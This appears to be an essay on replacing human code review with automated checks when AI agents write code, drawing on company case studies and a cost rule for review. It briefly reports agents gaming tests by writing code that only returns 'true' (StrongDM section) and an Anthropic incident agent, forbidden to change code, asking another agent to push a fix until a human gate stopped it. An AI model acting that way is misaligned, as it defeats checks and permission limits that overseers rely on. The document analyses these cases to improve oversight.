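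Test scenarios are hard to keep secret from the agent. Agents may have seen a public benchmark's solutions in training or may find them online, so FrontierCode gives a score of zero to runs that consulted such sources, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A company's private scenarios are safer at first, but each failure report that reaches the agent reveals something about them. If the agent can retry indefinitely, the scenarios gradually become ordinary tests. A team can reduce this leakage by holding back a few scenarios for a single final check.

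### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

If agents can reliably build what a specification describes, people could review the specification and let sensors check the code. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification that correctness can be checked. Cognition says models have become very good at following long, careful instructions, which supports this approach.

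Its example of such instructions shows how much someone has to write. The task, from another benchmark, is to build a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions specify the exact version to match, the features to leave out, how the tests will measure speed, and how much faster the program must be. They also require the program to treat the number 1 and the value "true" as equal, as Python does. Few people write requests this detailed for everyday changes, and the writer must know about the awkward cases in advance.

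A short specification is easier to review but leaves more for the agent to decide. The owner's sentence about three or more of an item would probably pass a review, because it looks complete until someone thinks of the lamp. Zeng and colleagues found that errors also survive in specifications that experts have written and checked.

Before writing any code, the agent can restate the request as explicit rules. The owner could then reject the rule "any three items count" in a few seconds. But the agent can list only the choices it notices. It might never mention the lamp if it assumed from the start that a discount applies to the whole basket.

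## What happened where sensors took over approval

Several companies already let some changes merge without a person's approval. Their reports describe products in daily use, unlike the benchmarks and experiments in earlier sections. But most of the reports come from companies that sell coding agents, and none compares similar changes with and without human review.

### The Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Wang, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes it has only moved the work from reviewing to repairing.

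A typical change goes through eight stages:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the linter and the build, which assembles the program. A second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Once the pull request is open, automatic checks cover code style, types, tests on several platforms, and the building and packaging of the program. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Review agents look for bugs and vote on each other's findings, and a separate AI review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.
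4. A classifier assesses the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no one, one person or two people.
5. The change enters a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest main code with the change applied. This can expose two changes that work separately but not together.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first. The change sits behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off without another release.
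7. Customers who have chosen the "latest" version get the change before those on the "stable" version.
8. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, fix the fault with another change, or revert.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The parts paddo lists are billing, the auto-updater, and the files that configure the automatic checks.

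Agents also do much of the work between opening a pull request and merging it. Osmani (2026) says in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent on this team commonly deals with the problems reviewers raise, so the pull request's author may return to find one round of fixes already made. People remain responsible under the rule "You land it, you own it".

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more pull requests in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

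These results show that a team can merge far more code with less human reading without its revert rate rising, but not that human approval was useless. Removing an approval can't make a change safer by itself, so something else must have lowered the rate, such as better models, better checks or an influx of easy changes. The last stage also lets the team handle a fault without a revert, by turning off a flag or fixing the fault with a new change. If the team did this more often, the reverted share could fall even if faults were just as common.

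This team's process has also had problems. One was the pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, which led to the limit of three rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Old bugs are worth finding, but an author shouldn't have to fix them all to merge an unrelated change.

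### Approval elsewhere at Anthropic

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes the company-wide rules at Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80 percent of merged code. Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. When an AI reviewer approves a change, the system records the reviewer's reasons, and people later check a sample weighted toward the riskier approvals.

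A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. It gains more independence only once the team trusts it.

Clinton estimates that the current automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. These bugs are a hard test because they all got past the checks in place at the time, but they are also the ones a company most wants to stop.

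Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents. It may read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it may not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the fix. Clinton concludes that limits should apply to what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

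Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19 percent of its pull requests. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35 percent. Automatic approval could have contributed to that fall only indirectly, for example by giving reviewers more time for the other changes.

### OpenAI's agent-written product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that OpenAI built without any hand-written code. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven directed the coding agent Codex, which produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product.

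People could review the pull requests but did not have to. Codex reviewed its own change, requested reviews from other agents and revised the change until they all approved it. Codex often merged the change itself.

The team relied heavily on computational sensors. It divided each business area into six layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface. Custom linters and structural tests, which check how the code fits together, rejected dependencies that broke this order. Other linters enforced naming conventions, a standard log format and limits on file size, and their error messages included instructions for fixing each violation. Codex wrote the linters. It could also start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs, so an engineer could ask it to get the startup time under 800 milliseconds and expect it to measure the result.

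Few of these checks blocked a merge. When a test failed only some of the time, the team often ran it again later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a project with less output, but argues that here mistakes were easy to correct and waiting would have held up a lot of work. The argument also depends on who uses the product, because colleagues testing an early version will forgive a broken page more easily than customers will forgive a failed payment.

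The linters did not keep the code tidy. Codex copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones, and the engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. A count of merged pull requests wouldn't reflect that time. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

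Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs, reverts or incidents, and says the team doesn't know how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over several years. The account shows that a small team can build a working product this way, but not how reliable the product is.

### StrongDM's rule against human code review

The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, went further and banned people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team had three members when Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, visited it in October 2025. It was building software that manages users' permissions across several connected services, which Willison calls the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

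The team found early on that agents would pass a narrow test by writing code that only returned "true". It therefore wrote scenarios that follow a user through a whole task, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

To run these scenarios safely, agents built imitations of six services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The software can go through thousands of scenarios an hour against them, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. The agents worked from each service's public documentation, and the team required the imitations to work with the popular libraries that developers use to connect to the real services. If an imitation still differs from the real service, the software could pass every scenario and fail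 for a customer.

An average satisfaction score also gives every failure the same weight. In permission software, one failed run in a thousand could produce a confusing message or let a former employee open the company's files.

McCarthy doesn't report results from customers' use, such as faults or incidents, so StrongDM's case illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works. The method is also expensive. McCarthy says a team that spends less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the approach interests him far less at that price. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the method changes who is responsible for how software behaves, and that existing regulation isn't ready for that change.

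### Stripe's checks before human review

The payment company Stripe has automated almost every step before approval but has kept human approval. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that work unattended, usually after an engineer sends them a request in Slack. The company's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year.

At Stripe, an ordinary program runs the linters at a fixed point instead of leaving the agent to decide whether to run them. They usually finish in under five seconds, and the agent fixes what they report before its code goes any further. A server then selects the relevant tests from over three million. Some failures have a known repair, which the server applies automatically. The agent gets one chance to fix the rest. After the second round of tests, the work goes back to the engineer who requested it, even if some tests still fail.

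Stripe set this limit because test runs take time and money and further attempts bring smaller gains. The limit also gives the agent fewer chances to pass an imperfect check with incorrect work.

The engineer looks at the result and, if it seems good, asks a colleague to review it. By the time of the second *Minions* article, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week, all with human review. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports that AI assistants helped with over 57,000 pull requests in March 2026, up 140 percent in three months. Neither *Minions* article reports how many faults the reviewers caught, so we can't tell whether their work was worthwhile. Still, Stripe's experience shows that a company can produce agent-written code on a large scale without giving up human approval.

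### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best data on how review changes come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers who had no product to sell. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis.

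Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
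| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company dealt with the extra pull requests mostly by moving review to automated reviewers, and late in the period it also began to approve some changes automatically. But if the "before" figures describe early 2025, people also reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests at the end as at the start, because the total had grown so much. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

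Monperrus predicted that human approval would become a formality as agents produced more code. Approvals without comments might be an early sign of this, though a reviewer may also read a sound change closely and have nothing to add.

The number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the number of pull requests rose faster, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. They point out that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes.

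Human review has also become less thorough in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46 percent for those without detectable AI use. So when agents add to reviewers' workload, code written by people may also get less attention.

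### Amazon adds reviewers after outages

Amazon is the closest public example of a company that brought human approval back after an incident. In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a senior employee who told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which gave an engineer wider permissions than expected, and says any tool could have caused the same problem. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, without specifying who counts as a peer.

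In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one in which customers could not check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which a senior manager planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

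Amazon denies that it introduced such a requirement. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reports that for 90 days, changes to 335 critical systems would need two reviews, regardless of who wrote the code.

It isn't clear that Amazon had removed human approval from these systems, so the outages are poor evidence of what happens when a company removes it. If Amazon's explanation is right, the incident with the wiki involved no AI-written code, so reviewing such code would not have prevented it. Amazon did respond to the outages by adding people where a mistake could do the most damage.

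### What revert rates leave out

The most encouraging results above are about reverts, but a revert rate can fall even if each kind of change stays equally risky. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month, and reverts 1 percent of the 500 easy ones and 5 percent of the 500 difficult ones. That is 30 reverts, or 3 percent overall. If agents then add another 1,000 easy changes a month, the team reverts 40 of 2,000, or 2 percent. The rate has fallen by a third, although neither kind of change has become safer and the team has more reverts.

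The same effect distorts comparisons between automatically approved changes and changes that humans review. A team usually automates approval for its safest changes first, so those changes should have fewer reverts even if the human reviewers never catch anything.

A comparison over time has a different problem, because models, tools, staff and the product all change along with the review process. A team could learn more by taking changes that its policy allows to merge automatically, sending a random half to human reviewers anyway, and tracking both halves for several months. This would show what reviewers add for that class of change.

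Reverts also count only faults that someone notices, and a recent change has had less time to cause trouble than an old one.

Rare disasters are even harder to measure. If human review prevented one $1 million loss in every 20,000 changes, it would be worth an average of $50 per change. A team that stopped reviewing and merged 5,000 changes would still have about a 78 percent chance of seeing no such loss, even if stopping was a bad decision.

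Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the tools they describe, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. The published cases therefore probably look better than the typical one, even if their figures are accurate.

### When human review pays

A team can estimate whether a human review is worth its cost with a simple rule. Review pays if

*p* × *m* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the change is faulty, *m* is the sensors' miss rate, *d* is the share of missed faults a person would catch, *L* is the loss from a fault that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

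The following numbers are invented. Suppose 5 percent of changes are faulty, the sensors miss 30 percent of the faults, and a reviewer would catch 30 percent of the faults they miss. Then 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0045, so about one review in 220 prevents a fault. If a fault costs $2,000, the average review saves $9. If a fault costs $50,000, it saves $225. At $50 per review, reviewing saves money only if a fault costs more than about $11,000.

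Measured values of *d* are hard to find. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught about 36 percent of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed, though that figure depends on the benchmark's even split between bugs found before and after the merge. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39 percent of the defects that the automatic checks had missed. So 30 percent is a reasonable guess for a careful reviewer, but probably too high for one who has twice as many changes to approve as last year.

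**Risk tiers** follow from the rule. A spelling correction has a low *p* and a low *L*, so nobody needs to approve it. A second reviewer is worth paying for only when the loss is large, because the first has already caught some of the faults. If the second would catch 15 percent of the faults that the sensors and the first reviewer both missed, the second review saves 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.15 × *L*. That is about $79 when the loss is $50,000 and about $3 when it is $2,000.

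The rule also helps explain the Claude Code team's list of code that always needs human review. A billing error can affect many customers before anyone notices. A broken auto-updater may be unable to deliver its own fix. A change to the automatic checks' configuration files could switch those checks off, which would raise *m* for every later change.

**Easy reversal** reduces *L*. If the Claude Code team releases a faulty feature to its colleagues first and turns it off within an hour, a fault that could have cost $50,000 might cost $2,000. In the example, this lowers the value of a review from $225 to $9, so the team can reasonably skip the review. But a feature flag can't recover leaked data or restore deleted records, so changes that risk such harm still need review before they merge.

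Better sensors reduce *m*, but they also cost money. StrongDM's AI team recommends spending $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, which would pay for 20 human reviews at $50 each.

The weak point of a tier system is that each change must be assigned to a tier before anyone knows what it will do. Suppose 2 percent of the changes in the $2,000 tier could cause a loss of $500,000. The average value of a review in that tier would rise from $9 to about $54, enough to justify reviewing every change. Misclassifying a small share of changes can therefore undo the case for automatic approval. This is a good reason to check a sample of automatic approvals, as Anthropic does, and to look for misclassified changes as well as bugs.

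## What human review does besides finding errors

Besides preventing faults, reviewers learn how the code works, take responsibility for releasing it, and sometimes refuse a change that has nothing technically wrong with it. The rule for when human review is worthwhile is based only on the faults a reviewer prevents, so under that rule no review would be worthwhile if sensors missed nothing.

### What Microsoft's developers expected and what they got

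The best-known study of these other benefits is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), which is much older than coding agents. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft employees review code, interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

People said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects. But Osmani (2026) points out in *The Code Nobody Reads* that only 14 percent of the comments were about defects, mostly small mistakes in logic. Review also spread knowledge, kept people aware of their colleagues' work and produced better solutions to problems. Osmani therefore thinks "the machines will review it" is a weaker answer than it sounds.

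The 14 percent may understate how often reviewers found defects. Bacchelli and Bird only used discussions with at least two comments, which left out any bug that a reviewer reported and the code's author fixed without replying. They also relied on what people said and wrote, and did not test whether reviewers knew the code better afterwards.

Human review has always been an imperfect way to share knowledge. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which understanding the reason for a change was one of the three biggest difficulties. Only 26 percent of the developers always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review.

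### Whether teams still understand their code

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, released a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and that 47 percent said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

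In the survey, 82 percent of respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change affected the architecture and how far a failure could spread. So a team can keep human approval and still lose much of the understanding that review is supposed to provide.

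CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review tools and benefits if companies think their reviewers are overwhelmed. The survey also measures opinion, so it doesn't show whether understanding has fallen. Someone who is only fairly confident may understand the code well.

Who reviews a change also affects how far knowledge spreads. Agarwal and colleagues report that the developer who started the agent was the only person to review 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests in public projects, compared with a corresponding share of 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Such a review may catch faults, but it doesn't teach anyone else about the change.

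Houck reports a similar warning from the engineers behind Meta's automatic review system, which had merged more than 331,000 changes. They say knowledge transfer could suffer as automation expands, and they recommend that organisations monitor this.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, meaning an understanding of how the parts work together. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, by the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026), quotes the team as adding "we don't think anyone needs to". In claudenews's reading, the team means that engineers can ask the AI model to explain whichever part they need.

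Plausibly, nobody has a complete mental model of the code. Claudenews concedes that many teams already work with partial understanding, and agents have made the code harder to understand fully. Wang reports that the number of changes merged per day in Anthropic's main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Wang still names shared understanding as one of the two jobs of code review.

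The claim that nobody needs such a model is harder to defend. Claudenews asks how the team would notice a confident but wrong explanation if the same AI model both writes and explains the code. This is a comment on a news story, not evidence from inside the team, but paddo's objection to Anthropic's review process supports the same concern. If several Claude reviewers can share a blind spot, Claude's explanation of the code could share it too.

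Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, argues that people would still have a reason to understand code even if every explanation of it were correct. Understanding code helps people verify it, which agents are learning to do for themselves, but it also helps people take part in the project. A project involves many rounds of work, and people need a good grasp of the system to think of what to do next.

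Suppose the online shop's owner wants to sell gift cards. A developer who knows how the shop calculates refunds will ask what happens when a customer returns something bought with a gift card, while one who relies on explanations might never ask about refunds. In the SE Radio interview, Böckeler similarly says that people who understand their codebase find it easier to tell a model what they need.

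Neither side has strong evidence. Claude Code's falling revert rate covers only June to September, while Litt compares lost understanding to a debt that causes trouble later. A team may manage without anyone who understands the whole program, as long as somebody understands each important part. It is more dangerous if nobody understands a part such as billing, because the team then depends on an agent's explanation when billing fails.

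### Explanations, design documents and pair work

Monperrus would partly replace the knowledge people gain from review with explanations that agents write on demand. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 78 percent of respondents had already used AI to explain or understand existing code, and 66 percent of those users rated it very or extremely effective. Only 47 percent of those who used AI for code review rated it as highly. However, developers could rate a convincing explanation highly even if it was wrong.

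The way a change is explained can help a reviewer understand it. Litt has an agent write a document that gives the background first, then the purpose of the change, and then the code in a sensible order. For a change to a video game's perspective, the document explained the game engine and let him drag rocks around a garden to see how their coordinates changed. He also uses quizzes to check his understanding. This is one developer's practice, and he works for Notion, whose product can host such documents.

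Kamalı and colleagues warn that a junior developer who asks a chatbot about a change may skip debating the design with the change's author. The junior would lose a chance to learn from a colleague, and over time the team would become less capable. This is a prediction, but the chatbot's explanation is private, so the author doesn't find out what confused the reader and nobody else hears the answer.

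Design documents are better for recording why a team made a choice, since code often doesn't contain the reason. Several people can read and dispute a document before an agent starts work. But the code can later stop matching the document, so the team needs tests for the most important decisions.

Pair work, in which two people direct an agent together, comes closest to replacing the mentoring, but it takes two people's time and teaches only those two. Reading an important part of the code as a group teaches more people. Houck says developers would ideally spend about 7 percent of their time on review, or a little under three hours of a 40-hour week. A team that stopped reading routine changes could use one of those hours to read code as a group.

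A team can test whether people understand the program, whichever substitute it chooses. For example, a developer could predict what a telephone customer would pay with a discount code that expired yesterday, then run the shop's program to check. This test doesn't depend on an agent's explanation being right.

### Finding a fault and answering for it

A sensor can detect that a shop is overcharging customers. The person responsible for the error has to explain it to the customers, decide on refunds and change how the team works, and may lose their job over it.

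Even a perfect sensor would not settle some of these decisions. If it reports three minor faults the day before a big sale, someone still has to decide whether to release the program anyway. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* gives a similar reason for keeping lawyers involved in legal review, where the company has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

Osmani thinks every change needs a person who is responsible for the decision to release it, but that this person need not read every line. Engineers disagree about who that person is. In the LeadDev survey, respondents considered a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automatic system merges. For such a change, 48 percent would hold the person who requested it accountable, and 14 percent the person who approved it. A team that drops human approval should therefore decide who is accountable before an incident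 occurs.

The person also needs a realistic chance to do the job. In the SE Radio interview, Böckeler says that people must remain accountable, but criticises organisations that demand more output and then blame individuals when something breaks. An engineer who has to produce 50 pull requests a week can't examine each one closely, so naming that engineer as responsible doesn't make the software safer.

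CodeRabbit tries to keep engineers responsible for changes that merge without human review. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes there merge without a human reviewer, and that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without requesting a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to judge risk carefully, though it could also discourage them from taking on difficult work.

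### What written rules demand

Some organisations can't decide for themselves how to check a change. Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which banks and card companies enforce through contracts. Version 4.0.1 requires these companies to review their custom software for security weaknesses and fix any they find before release.

The standard allows manual review, automatic review or a combination, so a suitable automatic check can satisfy this requirement. If manual review is used, the reviewer must not be the author and must know secure coding and review techniques, and management must approve the change before release.

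Under a separate requirement for changes to live systems, the company must document the reason for each change and its effect on security, test the change, prepare a way to recover from failure, and record approval by "authorized parties". Sensors can supply the test results, but it is much less clear that a program could be an authorized party, so a company should ask its assessor before letting an AI classifier approve such changes.

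The US standards agency NIST leaves more to the organisation in its guidance on secure software development. Under practice PW.7.1, an organisation can choose code review (a person reads the code), code analysis (tools check it) or both, so an automatic check alone can be enough. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

Neither document requires a person to read every change, but the Linux kernel's policy requires this for AI-written code, along with the human submitter's signature. No sensor can meet that requirement, however accurate. Teams can also set such a rule themselves. In its course on AI review, Anthropic tells them to block each merge until a code owner, a person assigned to that part of the codebase, approves it.

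### Correct changes that a team should refuse

The fix that made the shop's telephone-order page refuse expired codes did what the developer had asked, and it passed every sensor.

But suppose most telephone customers order from a printed catalogue, which often arrives late, so the staff have always accepted its codes for a week after they expire. Nobody wrote this down, and the software contains no sign of it because the page never checked the date. A reviewer who used to work beside the telephone staff would reject that part of the change. Without that reviewer, the shop would probably learn about the practice from customer complaints.

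This is arguably a fault in the specification, but no check could have found it by comparing the code with written documents. An agent could have asked the staff if something had indicated the need. A human reviewer who had never met the staff would also have approved the change, so the team needs a reviewer who knows them.

A team may also refuse a change because it doesn't want the feature. Gill says that product managers used to select ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he calls review "the only gate left". Teams could go back to selecting ideas first, so that they don't have to check features they don't want. Selecting ideas earlier would not have helped with the telephone page, because nobody thought about it until the review.

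Companies that sell coding agents have little commercial reason to exaggerate what their agents can't do, yet they too leave some of these judgements to people. Anthropic wants product managers and designers involved for their product sense and taste, though it expects the need for human involvement to change as models improve. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on OpenAI's Codex, told LeadDev that responsibilities tied to "context, accountability, and taste" remain uniquely human.

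Teams can try to recover unwritten knowledge from old reviews. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) describes trying to build an automatic gate that a pull request must pass before anyone is asked to look at it. Cate began by having Claude identify the strongest reviewers on an open-source team.

Old comments contain only the objections that somebody wrote down, so they would not reveal the shop's catalogue rule if it had never come up. They may also reflect personal disputes. Cate calls review subjective work with an "illusion of objectivity", and found as a manager that conflict in a team was most likely to show during review. A gate built from such comments could turn one reviewer's dislike of a colleague's style into a rule for everyone, so someone who knows the team has to decide which objections should become rules. Once the shop's reviewer has explained the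 catalogue codes, the team can write a test for them.
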